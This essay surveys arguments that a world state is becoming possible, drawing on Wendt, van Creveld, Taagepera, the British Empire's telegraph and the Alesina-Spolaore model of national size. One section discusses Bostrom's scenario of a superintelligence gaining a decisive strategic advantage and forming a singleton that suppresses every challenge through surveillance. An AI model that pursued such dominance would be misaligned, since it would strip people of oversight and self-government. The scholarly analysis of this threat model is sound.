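# Could superintelligence make a single world state possible? The arguments from communication, welfare and the decline of war

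## What a world state is, and the three arguments that one is becoming possible

A world state is a single state whose territory is the whole Earth. People have proposed versions of the idea for centuries. Dante argued in the early 1300s that only a universal monarch could settle quarrels between rulers of equal rank. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre drew up a permanent federation of Europe's princes in 1713, and Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) covers all three proposals, and much of the history it describes consists of objections.

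Two newer claims have revived interest in a world state. One is that slow trends are making it possible, because communication has improved, people's prosperity depends less on the state they live in, and states fight each other less. The other is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of intellectual work, could put a single decision-maker in charge of the world regardless of those trends.

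### States, world states and singletons

Many political scientists start from Max Weber's definition of a state as an organisation that successfully claims the sole right to use force within a territory. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003) applied this definition to the whole Earth. He concluded that a world state would require states to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and give a common body the final say on when anyone may use force.

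That surrender of power is deep but narrow. Wendt's world state could leave culture, the economy, local politics and even armies to today's countries, so long as a common authority decided when those armies fought. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) reduced this to a rule that no nation uses force without authorisation from the United Nations. Even this narrow surrender would not be easy. Members of the European Union have given up control over many matters, but Wendt points out that they have moved least on their armed forces, the one area where a world state needs them to give up control.

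A singleton is a looser concept than a world state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and who holds which territory.

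A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons, and both would also be world states. Bostrom's other examples include a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or block from carrying out its plans. Such a machine might do so little that people hardly noticed it. It could, for example, guarantee security and leave existing countries to run everything else. Whether to call that a world state depends on how much of the world's force the machine claims for itself.

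A moral code could be a singleton without any ruler. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people obey it and can easily check on each other, everyone else does better by joining, so the code spreads until everyone follows it. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it is also detailed enough to steer what humanity does as a whole. It is not a state, because no organisation claims the sole right to use force.

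A world state might also not be a singleton. Bostrom would not call a government of the whole Earth a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach. A world state that a rebellion could topple is not a singleton either, because a singleton must be durable by definition and a world state need not be. Someone could therefore show that a world state might form and still be far from showing that a singleton might.

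### What "feasible" runs together

Asking whether a world state is feasible can mean asking whether one could form, whether those who now hold power would accept it, or whether it would last. The answers can be very different. Rousseau, quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought Saint-Pierre's proposed federation was so plainly in everyone's interest that if it existed for a single day it would last forever. But he also thought the princes would never agree to it. He believed only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm all at once than the federation would prevent over ages.

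Kant wrote in 1795 that laws lose force as a government extends its range, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Two centuries later, John Rawls followed him, expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions kept fighting for their freedom. Both worries are about what would happen after a world state formed, so they would stand even if every government agreed to join.

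Governments could also fail to form a world state even if they all wanted one. Living under a common power may be in every state's interest, but it may still be foolish for any of them to disarm first, because nobody can enforce the agreement until that power exists. Wendt raises this problem against Hobbes, whose theory explains why people should obey an existing state much better than it explains how they would create one. A conqueror could avoid the problem because conquest doesn't require agreement, but resistance would later return and threaten the new state's survival.

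### The arguments from communication, welfare and peace

Set out in steps, the argument from communication goes roughly like this:

1. How much territory a government can hold depends mainly on how fast it can send orders, receive reports and move officials and troops.
2. Messages now cross the Earth in under a second, and troops can cross it in a day or two.
3. So one government could now hold the whole Earth.

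The first premise is the one that needs support, because slow communication may not have been the main limit on old empires. Rival armies and populations that did not want to belong also limited them. If distance was only one of several limits, removing it may change little. Separatist movements can also use telephones as well as governments can.

The argument from welfare depends on welfare decoupling, a weakening of the tie between a state and its citizens' prosperity. The term has two readings, which lead to different arguments. On reading A, citizens' prosperity depends less on their state. For example, a foreign company pays their wages, they hold their savings in foreign shares, and they could move abroad if they had to. On reading B, the state's income and power depend less on its citizens. A government with oil wells, or one day with fully automated factories, can manage without their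 taxes and work. A country can fit one reading without the other. An oil state that pays its citizens generously fits reading B but is close to the opposite of reading A, since its citizens live off the state.

Reading A gives an argument about what the public would put up with:

1. People want a state of their own mainly because their prosperity depends on it.
2. Their prosperity depends on it less than it used to.
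3. So they will mind less if a larger state absorbs it.

The first premise is again the doubtful one. Many people have wanted national independence even when it would greatly lower their living standards. And even if people cared only about prosperity, those who could get rich in a state of any size would have no more reason to join a bigger one than to break away into a smaller one. Economists who model the size of countries emphasize this point, because free trade reduces the economic disadvantages of being small.

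Reading B is about rulers:

1. Rulers have had to listen to their citizens because they needed their taxes, work and military service.
2. They need these less and less.
3. So rulers could merge their states into a larger one over their citizens' objections.

Rulers who no longer need anybody's consent at home could perhaps join a world state, but it is hard to see why they would want to, since they have more to lose by answering to a higher authority. The argument needs a separate premise about their motives, because neither oil nor automation gives them a reason to join.

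That leaves the argument from peace:

1. Separate states exist largely to fight other states and to protect their people from them.
2. States fight each other less than they did.
3. So there is less and less to keep them apart.

The argument is weak in its last step, from the decline of war to a world state. The decline of war may well make a world state less likely, because fear of war has been the main reason for wanting a world government. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars. If states can live in peace without a common ruler, they have less reason to accept one. Wendt holds that a world whose states keep the right to make war but do not use it is still not a world state, and he relies on a separate moral argument about democracy to get from one to the other. Most large states also grew by conquest, so a world state without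 conquest would have to form another way.

Wendt's explanation of how a world state might come about begins with the danger of war, so it does not assume peace. With no authority above them, states have a reason to seek better weapons. Rivals copy the weapons that work, and everyone ends up with more destructive arms. Following the political scientist Daniel Deudney, Wendt argues that this increases how large a state must be to protect anyone. Gunpowder and artillery favoured larger states, and nuclear missiles can destroy a state of any size in one attack. Yet he does not think this is enough to produce a world state, because states that can destroy each other may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. He therefore adds Hegel's claim that people and groups struggle until others recognise them as equals, and that mutual recognition gradually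 produces a shared identity.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied to the claim that a world state is inevitable by arguing that very little besides death is beyond the reach of human free will. That objection seems right, but it does not count against the weaker claim that a world state is possible.

### Van Creveld's account of the state in decline

Martin van Creveld, a military historian at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, drew a different conclusion from the same three trends. In *The Fate of the State*, van Creveld (1996) starts with war, arguing that states exist above all to fight other states and that this need gave them tax-collecting bureaucracies, note-issuing banks and regular armies. Nuclear weapons ended large wars between the states that had them, first the superpowers and later bitter enemies such as India and Pakistan. Armies also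 shrank. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 was a seventh of the size of the force Germany had used to invade the Soviet Union fifty years earlier.

Van Creveld (1999) expanded the case to book length in *The Rise and Decline of the State*. Its sixth chapter, "The decline of the state", covers the waning of major war, the retreat of welfare and the internationalization of technology, and adds disorder inside states and citizens' loss of faith in them as further signs of decline. War also explains much of the growth of welfare, because governments that relied on conscripts could not neglect the people who supplied them. Van Creveld even says that schooling and health services would probably have grown much more slowly without the need to wage war. If that is true, the trends in war and welfare are not independent evidence, because states that stop fighting lose one of their reasons for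 looking after people.

The retreat of welfare is the least convincing part. From the late 1970s governments sold off industries and let benefits shrink in real value. But van Creveld concedes in his 1996 essay that even the countries that praised capitalism most loudly had made little progress in cutting their bureaucracies, and even less in cutting taxes as a share of GDP. He writes that the state's policy became "to take more and more but give less and less". This partly fits reading A of welfare decoupling, but it doesn't support reading B, because a government that takes more and more from its citizens still depends on them for its income.

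His treatment of technology is better, because he shows that it both strengthened states and pushed them to cooperate. Telegraphs and railways let governments control whole continents. But a telephone, unlike a plough or a musket, is useless until it is connected to others, and a network is much less useful if it stops at the border. States could refuse to connect, as North Korea did, but this left their economies backward. Those that connected had to join international bodies to regulate the networks. The railways got such a body in the 1860s, and a century later there were hundreds.

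None of this amounts to a world state, and van Creveld does not claim that it does. The 1996 essay describes existing states as "either combining into larger communities or falling apart", while organisations that are not states take over some of their work. The preface to the 1999 book lists three likely outcomes: some states will collapse, as Yugoslavia did, some will give up part of their sovereignty and integrate, as in Europe, and some will loosen their hold on their citizens' lives. By 2006 he had become more careful about the decline itself. The 1996 essay says that the state "is dying" and that this is happening everywhere, whereas *The Fate of the State Revisited* (van Creveld, 2006) says that it "appears to be declining or dying" and that this is happening "in many places".

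The arguments from trends are missing a step. A weakened state can be replaced by a larger one, but also by several smaller ones, or by companies, charities and armed groups. Merger and breakup both happened at the end of the Cold War. Van Creveld credits Western broadcasting with a large part in the fall of the Eastern Bloc. East Germany, where millions watched West German television, then merged into a larger state, while the Soviet Union broke into fifteen states.

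Even when states combine, they may do so only within a region, and the result may not be a state. Van Creveld's lecture on the book, *The State*, observes that the European Union makes law, administers justice and issues money, but does not declare war or levy taxes. He denies that it is sovereign or a state, because he uses "state" more narrowly than Weber did, to mean an impersonal organisation with a legal identity separate from its rulers. Van Creveld (1999), in *Conclusions*, treats the state as only one of the forms that government has taken, and no more eternal than the forms before it. On that view, humanity could end up with more global government and still have no world state.

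### Bostrom's extrapolation

Bostrom is more willing to extrapolate. The singleton hypothesis holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it is more likely true than not, though he calls it an open question. Part of his evidence is that people moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues far enough, one agency will end up in charge.

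To quantify the same trend, Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the number of independent political communities fell from about 600,000 in 1000 BC to some 200 today. The fall is striking even if the figure for 1000 BC is doubtful, and even though the number rose again in the twentieth century. It is less useful as a forecast. The number fell by a factor of about 3,000 in 3,000 years and would have to fall by a further factor of 200 to reach one. At the same average rate, that would take roughly another 2,000 years, whereas Wendt guesses 100 to 200.

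Wendt replies that doubters must explain why states would ever stop merging, for instance when only two were left. One possible explanation is that earlier mergers usually involved an outsider to conquer or fear, and the last merger would have to happen without one.

### A separate route through superintelligence

Besides the argument from history, Bostrom thinks a singleton could follow from a technological breakthrough that gives one agency a decisive lead, and superintelligence is his leading candidate. In 1997 he defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people at nearly everything, from original scientific work to wise judgement and dealing with others (TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote the passage in an online reference entry). The range of abilities matters because a machine that surpassed people only at science might invent a weapon, while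 one that also surpassed them at persuasion and judgement could plan how to use it, negotiate, and run what it had won.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of part of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) explains that whether a project gains this advantage depends on the gap between it and the next one. In past technological races, the gap has been a few months to a few years, and how much that matters depends on the speed of progress. If the capability of AI doubles once a year, a project six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same project is 64 times as capable. This is why people who take this route seriously care so much about an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress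 that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI.

A leader with a large enough advantage would not need any of the three trends to create a world state. It would not need citizens to care less about their countries, states to be at peace, or communication between existing governments to improve, since it could build whatever systems of control it required. In Bostrom's account, the leader uses its superiority to stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies that matter for its security. It would not need the consent of those who hold power now. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and other security technologies could let a singleton put down every internal challenge, perhaps forever, though he adds that cryptography could make strongly centralised singletons harder to form.

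The resulting singleton might or might not be a world state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do about all the intellectual work people can, would become a de facto world government. Another possible outcome is a machine that keeps order in the background while countries carry on much as before.

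The route does need the gap, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. New technologies usually spread from their developers to everyone else through trade, copying or theft. A small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it generally earns more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

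The diffusion point is strong, and anyone who predicts that superintelligence will lead to a singleton has to explain why AI would be an exception. The 10,000-fold figure is less solid because it depends on the budget he chose. A project with a hundred times the money would need about a hundredth of the jump, and one backed by a large country's whole economy would need far less than that.

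## The British Empire and the telegraph: does faster communication make larger states?

When Kant wrote that laws lose force as a government extends its range, a letter from London to Calcutta went round Africa by sailing ship and took about half a year. A governor that far away could ignore an order, or receive it long after it had stopped making sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the loss of force to remoteness. If that is right, the obvious reply to Kant's objection is that no place on Earth is remote any more. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an order can reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away, in about 0.1 seconds, or slightly more because cables don't run straight.

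Hans Morgenthau, one of the founders of the modern study of international relations, took this reply much further. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he argued that technology had removed what used to stop world conquerors. A nation with a monopoly of nuclear weapons and of the main means of transport and communication could conquer the world and keep it conquered, as long as it kept the monopoly. The monopoly matters because technology such as radio would also help the conqueror's opponents if they had it.

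The AI researcher de Garis (2011) made a bolder forecast, that a democratic global state would form without conquest by about the middle of this century, mainly because of faster internet. He expected internet speed to double every year, so that everyone would soon receive the media of every country. Most of it would be in English, so children would learn English and small countries would broadcast in it, which would give more people a reason to learn it. Cheap lessons by satellite would create a global middle class that demanded democracy, and in his view democracies don't fight each other. Cultures would then converge, and regional blocs would merge to stay competitive until only one was left.

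Fifteen years on, the forecast looks bad. Fifteen doublings would have increased speeds by a factor of about 33,000, whereas typical home connections are perhaps tens of times faster than in 2011. De Garis's political forecast did worse. He assumed that two more countries would become democracies every year, but many countries have since become less democratic. A common language also doesn't ensure that people will stay in one state. Americans spoke the language of the empire they left in 1776, and so did most of the Irish in 1922. De Garis himself was unsure that his global state would survive, because he expected people to split bitterly over whether to build machines far more intelligent than humans, and thought a global civil war might follow.

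### How large empires have been

In *Size and Duration of Empires*, the political scientist Taagepera (1978) measured the areas of the largest empires since 3000 BC, mostly from maps in historical atlases. He found a long upward trend with three jumps. He attributed the jump around 2800 BC to the rise of cities, the one around 600 BC to better ways of delegating power, and the one around AD 1600 to faster communication.

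Nearly twenty years later, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) still credited the compass and the telegraph with the most recent increase, but he was no longer sure it was a separate jump. Some of his figures show why. The last column, which is not his, gives the fastest common way to send an order over a long distance.

| State | Area (million km²) | Date | Fastest order |
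|---|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persia | 5.5 | 500 BC | Relays of horsemen |
| Islamic Caliphate | 11.1 | 720 | Relays of horsemen |
| Jurchen empire (northern China) | 2.3 | 1126 | Relays of horsemen |
| Mongol empire | 24 | 1309 | Relays of horsemen |
| Spanish Empire | 13.7 | 1780 | Sailing ship |
| British Empire | 35.5 | 1920 | Telegraph |
| Russian Federation | 17.1 | 1991 | Satellite or cable |

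The four empires that relied on horsemen differ in size by a factor of ten. Taagepera doubts that Genghis Khan's technology or organisation was fundamentally better than that of the Persians seventeen centuries earlier. The largest state today can reach any of its officials instantly, yet it is smaller than the Mongol empire was.

Even the jump in the size of states around 600 BC was only partly due to faster communication. Persia built relay stations for its messengers, but the harder problem was to give governors enough power to govern without letting them become independent princes. China later dealt with this by dividing each province's government among three officials who watched each other, and by moving officials around.

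The early figures are unreliable. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) gives the example of the Median empire, listed in 1978 as the world's largest in 600 BC. Specialists on ancient Iran have serious doubts about how far it extended and whether it existed at all. The jump still appears if the Medes are left out, because Persia was even larger within a century.

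To get a forecast out of the data, Taagepera calculated an "effective number" of states, in which large states count for more than small ones:

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

Here A is the world's land area without Antarctica, and Aᵢ is the area of each state. A single state holding all the land gives N = 1, and ten equal states give N = 10. By this measure, the number of political units fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 9 in 1925, at the peak of the British Empire, then rose to 24 in 1995. The best-fitting curve is N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), where t is the year AD. It reaches 1 around the year 3800. Taagepera thought it highly unlikely that a world state would appear even briefly in the next six centuries.

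Taagepera cites others who extrapolated the growth of states and got very different dates for a world state. In 1967 Raoul Naroll gave it a 50% chance by 2200, while Robert Carneiro's projection reached a single state around 2300 and Louis Marano's around 3500. Naroll assumed there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. The method's answers range over 1,600 years, so it can't support much of a forecast, and Taagepera warns that extrapolation is not prediction without a model of what drives the trend.

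The communication argument is weaker if we count people instead of land. The effective number of states by population was already down to about 5 around AD 100, when Rome and Han China held much of humanity. It was about 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995. So the telegraph did not help to gather people under fewer governments than horsemen had. Much of the British Empire's record area was Australian desert and Canadian tundra. Almost no unclaimed wasteland is left, so any larger state will have to take its land, in Taagepera's phrase, "from someone else's hide".

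Faster messages haven't made large states last longer either. The median large state in his data stayed above half its peak size for 130 years, and that duration shows no trend over 5,000 years. By his area figures, the British Empire did so for about a century, from the 1840s to the mid-1940s.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, measured the lifetimes of empires and found that they follow an exponential distribution with a typical scale of 300 years, which means an old empire is as likely to end next year as a young one. A world state with the same odds would have about a 70% chance of lasting a century and a 4% chance of lasting a millennium. It might do better, since foreign enemies ended many of the empires in the sample and a world state would have none.

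### Two weeks from the capital

Speed might still limit the size of empires, even if most stayed well below that limit. In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel (2013) studied twenty empires, mostly with Taagepera's data, and claim that empires stop growing when the frontier is 14 days' travel from the capital by the fastest transport available. Persian couriers could reach the remotest provinces in 15 days, and Inca runners could get from the furthest frontier to Cuzco in 14. Marchetti and Ausubel's explanation is that subjects must renew their submission once a month, and 14 days each way makes 28. Aeroplanes can reach any place in less than two weeks, so a global empire is now possible, and they suggest it may be only a couple of generations away.

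Marchetti and Ausubel trace the monthly cycle to the fertility of women in prehistoric groups, which is speculation. A limit of some kind is more plausible, since a governor who waits months for reinforcements has to manage without them. But Marchetti and Ausubel concede that Spain and Britain, which had the largest empire in history, held territory far outside their limit by appointing viceroys, whom they call a "weak and dangerous solution". Russia also held Vladivostok for about forty years before any train could get there.

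The rule also fails in the other direction, because a state can lose territory that is within 14 days' travel. Imperial Airways began flying from London to Karachi in a week in 1929, but Britain still left India in 1947.

### London and India

In the 1830s a letter from London to India took five to eight months. Steamships and a land crossing of Egypt cut this to about six weeks by the 1850s, and from 1870 a telegram by undersea cable took about five hours. When George V opened the British Empire Exhibition in 1924, he sent himself a telegram round the world on British lines, and it came back in 80 seconds.

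Most of the British Empire's growth came before 1870, too early for the telegraph to explain it. On Taagepera's figures, the empire covered 23 million square kilometres in 1850, almost two-thirds of its eventual peak, and only 24.5 million in 1880. The telegraph may have helped with the African conquests that followed, but Britain acquired most of its territory when London could do little more than choose a governor, give him general instructions, and replace him if things went wrong.

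The cable changed London's control over its own officials. When Indian soldiers mutinied at Meerut on 10 May 1857, the news took more than six weeks to reach London, far too late for ministers to direct the response. But telegraph lines inside India carried a warning from Delhi to the Punjab ahead of the rebels, and British officers there disarmed many of their Indian regiments in time.

After 1870 the telegraph let ministers in London take part in a viceroy's decisions within the same week. Lord Northbrook, viceroy from 1872, quarrelled with London over cotton tariffs and Afghanistan and resigned in 1876. His successor, Lord Lytton, could still get his way. In 1878 he sent a mission towards Kabul through the Khyber Pass, although the cabinet had told him to wait, and the Second Afghan War followed within weeks. Ministers could reach Lytton in hours, but they relied on him for most of their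 information about the frontier.

The telegraph did much less for the government's hold over Indians. About a thousand senior officials ran a country of more than 300 million people, so British rule depended on Indian soldiers, policemen and clerks being willing to carry it out. By the time Britain most needed the telegraph to keep control, its opponents were using the telegraph and the railways too. Indian politicians founded the Congress in 1885, and its delegates came by rail from all over the country. When police beat unarmed protesters at the Dharasana salt works in May 1930, the American reporter Webb Miller cabled an account. Telegraph officials in India at first held it back, but it got through, and some 1,350 newspapers printed it.

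In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy went on strike at the navy's signals school in Bombay. They had the equipment and training to spread the news, and within days more than 10,000 men on ships and at bases from Karachi to Calcutta had joined them. By then Britain was deep in debt from the war and could not have replaced Indian forces with British ones. It left India in August 1947, even though it had the best communications any empire had ever had. Most of its other colonies became independent over the next two decades.

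Britain lacked the monopoly in Morgenthau's proviso, but it came closer to one than anyone else has. British companies owned around two-thirds of the world's undersea cables in the 1890s, and in August 1914 a British ship cut Germany's. But a telegraph network has to carry other people's messages to cover its costs, so Britain couldn't reserve its cables for its own use.

Faster communication may even have hurt the empire more than it helped. A few thousand officials can run a country by post, but a mass movement spread over a subcontinent can hardly act together that way, so cheap and fast messages made more difference to the Indian National Congress than to the viceroy. Telegraphs also connected Indians to London, and many Indians used the connection to argue for leaving the empire. Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that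 a world government would need a much more integrated world society than existed in the mid-twentieth century, and that without one it would have to rule by authoritarian means.

### What superintelligence would add to speed

Messages on Earth already travel within a small factor of the speed of light, so a superintelligence could speed them up very little. Its speed of thought might even bring back some of the delay. To a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, a delay of 0.1 seconds would be like 28 hours, which is longer than a telegram took to reach Bombay in 1870 but much shorter than messages took to cross the Persian Empire.

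AI does add translation. A single government could publish its laws in every language and hear complaints in all of them. A large state has a heterogeneity cost, meaning what people lose when one policy has to serve a population with differing languages, values and wishes. Translation lowers only the part of this cost that comes from language. Good translation also undercuts de Garis's forecast of cultural convergence, which depended on people learning English, because people who can follow everything in their own language have less reason to learn it.

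Reading and checking reports look more important. The ministers who dealt with Lytton could not have read every report from every district, or sent someone to check whether they were true. A superintelligence could check the reports of every official on Earth at once, comparing them with tax records, satellite pictures and each other. The state could watch everyone else in the same way, but even a government that left its citizens alone would gain a great deal from being able to trust its own officials.

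A more radical idea is to replace the staff. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, starts with companies. Big companies spread fixed costs over more output, and monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost instead of adding a profit at every step. They stop growing because the people in them want different things. Managers have to monitor, audit and bargain with employees who may hide what they know, and these costs rise faster than the number of employees.

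Suppose that all the workers are copies of one AGI and want what the chief executive wants. They can get honest information from each other. Almost all the costs of differing aims disappear, and the company can keep growing. If efficiency is all that counts, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run everything. Some countries might therefore nationalise their industries, put them under a single AGI, and outcompete countries that do not.

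The argument is about economies, but it also applies fairly well to governments. A viceroy who was a copy of the prime minister's own AI would not pursue its own policy on Afghanistan, and nobody would need to appoint three officials to watch each other. If disloyal governors limited the size of empires, using copies would remove that limit. This assumes that the copies share a goal and keep it after years of dealing with different provinces. The argument also leaves out the people being governed, such as the sailors in Bombay, who need not share that goal. An official who agrees perfectly with London may be less able to notice when the province disagrees.

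The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to the post, raised another difficulty. In his experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand, not that he disagreed with it. Copies with identical goals would still have to tell each other what they knew. Dai answered that a company could let each division run almost like a separate firm, with a chief executive who stepped in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to think that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, partly because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite badly.

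Friedrich Hayek made the general form of Shah's objection in 1945, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that an economy runs mostly on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle, which ship has room for more cargo, and which customer would accept a substitute. No one person has all this knowledge, much of it never gets into statistics, and it is often out of date by the time it reaches a planning office. Prices solve this problem because people can see from them what has become scarcer without having to know why. Many intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and Dai cites the Soviet case as a warning against using theory to predict the future, including in his own post.

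A superintelligence would weaken Hayek's objection without removing it. It could collect far more detail than Soviet planners and act on it within seconds. It would still struggle to learn things that people have never put into words or have no reason to reveal, such as the most they would pay for something. It could also leave decisions to copies of itself in every town, or leave markets alone and enforce the law. Hayek's objection therefore counts much more against a world state that plans everything than against one that controls only the use of force. In 1939 Hayek argued for a federation of states, partly because he thought it would limit how much any government could plan.

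Cryptography protects knowledge that people want to keep from the state. In 1930 officials could pick out Miller's story because they could read it. If every message had been in a cipher they could not break, they would have had to let everything through or stop everything, and stopping everything would have cut off the merchants and banks whose business helped to pay for the empire. Bostrom thinks cryptography may become a bigger obstacle to central control as people move more of their lives and work online. It may matter less to a government that can get into phones and computers before their owners encrypt anything.

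## Why the number of countries rose after 1945

Britain left India in 1947, near the start of a large increase in the number of countries. *UN Member States on the Record* lists 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members today. These figures exaggerate the rise, because the United Nations began as a wartime alliance and left out defeated and neutral countries such as Japan and Switzerland. The 51 also include India and the Philippines, which were not yet independent, and Ukraine, which was part of the Soviet Union. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) gives a better count of 76 independent countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002.

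Most of the new countries were former colonies, first in Asia and then in Africa. In 1960 alone the UN admitted 17 members, 16 of them African, and by 1980 it had 154. More countries formed when the communist federations broke up in the early 1990s. The Soviet Union became fifteen states, Yugoslavia eventually became six (seven with Kosovo, which is not a UN member), and Czechoslovakia became two. By 1994 the UN had 185 members. It has admitted no new members since South Sudan in 2011, the longest gap in its history.

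Very few countries merged. Tanganyika and Zanzibar formed Tanzania in 1964, North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975, and the two Yemens and the two Germanies united in 1990. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958 and split three years later.

Communication, trade and peace between large states all improved after 1945, yet the number of countries rose by a factor of two and a half. This is the clearest evidence against a simple trend towards one state. Many of the new countries were tiny. By 1995, 87 countries had fewer than 5 million people, and 35 of them had fewer than 500,000.

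### Fixed costs and differing wishes

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, set out the standard model of how many countries there should be. In the model, a larger country benefits from spreading the fixed cost of government over more people, but has the disadvantage that one government must serve a population whose preferences differ more.

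In a simplified version of the model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and their total population is 1. A person's position on the line represents both where they live and what kind of government they want, so neighbours want similar governments. Each country is a stretch of the line with a single government. Voters put the government in the middle of the country because the median voter is there.

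Every government costs k, however many people it serves. In a country of size s, each person's share is k/s. A person also loses a for each unit of distance between them and their government. Distances in the country range from 0 to s/2, so the average is s/4. The average cost per head is therefore

C(s) = a·s/4 + k/s

The heterogeneity cost a·s/4 rises with size, while the fixed cost per head falls. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means a/4 = k/s², so the best size is

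s = 2·√(k/a)

With a = 100 and k = 1, the best size is 0.2, which gives five countries. The average loss per head is then 10, half from the cost of government and half from living under a government that differs from what people want. In a single world state, government would cost only 1 per head, but people would lose an average of 25 because the government would be far from what they want.

One state costs a/4 + k per head and two states cost a/8 + 2k, so one state is at least as good as two only if k is at least a/8. In the example, government would have to become 12.5 times as expensive, or a would have to fall from 100 to 8.

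*Coalitional Stability and Economic Efficiency* (Dahm 2002) restates the 1997 paper's results using the ratio c = a/k. The efficient number of countries is √c/2, rounded up or down to a whole number, so c = 100 again gives five.

### Why voters would choose too many countries

The 1997 paper's best-known result is that voting leads to more countries than is efficient. If majorities decide on borders, the number of countries is the largest whole number below √(c/2), which is seven in the example. The cost per head is then about 10.6, compared with 10 at the efficient number.

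Suppose two neighbouring countries of size s vote on a merger that would put the new government on their old border. Everyone in the outer half of each country would be s/2 further from the government, while people in the inner halves would be no further away on average. The average distance would therefore rise by only s/4. But the people in the outer halves make up half of each country's voters, enough to deny the merger a majority, and they will vote against some mergers even when the savings on government exceed the average loss from the added distance.

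The people near the centre could pay the others to agree. David Friedman, reviewing Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, suggests this may explain the concessions Quebec has won from the rest of Canada. But Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, finds that governments rarely pay people for having unusual preferences. Minorities may not trust the payments to last, and sometimes the poor would have to pay the rich. One study of Japanese municipal mergers found that the government could have raised welfare by paying richer municipalities to merge, which would have been hard to defend politically.

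The claim that voting gives too many countries is less certain than the trade-off behind it. Dahm shows that if changes to borders need a two-thirds majority, the efficient number of countries can persist, but so can several inefficient numbers. Friedman points out that the result also depends on losses rising in proportion to distance. If they rise faster, a small minority at the edge may lose an enormous amount and still not have the votes to leave, and countries will then be too large. This matters for a world state because a minority that lost every vote would have no other country to move to.

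A world state would also have to survive attempts to leave it. In Dahm's version, some group would unanimously prefer to form its own country unless c is below about 19.8. With c = 100, any group at either end of the line with between about 2% and 32% of humanity would be better off alone. When c is between 8 and 19.8, two states would be more efficient than one, but a world state that already existed would hold together.

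### Closed borders and dangerous neighbours

So far the only benefit of size is a cheaper government. A larger country also has a larger home market, which is valuable if trade across borders is difficult, and it is safer if its neighbours are dangerous. As an illustration, suppose these benefits are worth b·s to each person. The cost per head becomes a·s/4 + k/s − b·s, and the best size is

s = √(k/(a/4 − b))

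If b is a/4 or more, there is no such limit and one state is best. The table gives the cost per head with a = 100 and k = 1, first with open borders and peace (b = 0) and then with b = 21.

| Number of countries | Cost per head, b = 0 | Cost per head, b = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 5 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 10.4 |

The best number of countries is five when b = 0 and two when b = 21. At b = 23, one country would be as good as two. So freer trade and less war, taken alone, predict more countries.

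The figure of 21 is invented, but the formula has the same form as one that Alesina and colleagues derive from a model of trade. In their model each place makes something that every other place needs, and goods lose part of their value when they cross a border. Let ω measure openness, from 0 for no foreign trade to 1 for free trade, and let Y be income per head under free trade. Income per head in a country of size s is then Y·(ω + (1 − ω)·s), so b equals (1 − ω)·Y. Under free trade b is zero, so a country's size does not affect its income per head. Casella (2001), in *The Role of Market Size in the Formation of Jurisdictions*, used a different model to study whether the integration of markets changes how many governments people want.

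The expression for b also implies that, if borders still hinder trade, a rise in productivity increases Y and therefore b, which favours larger countries. Technology that makes everyone richer could thus push towards fewer states or more, depending on whether trade opens up at the same time.

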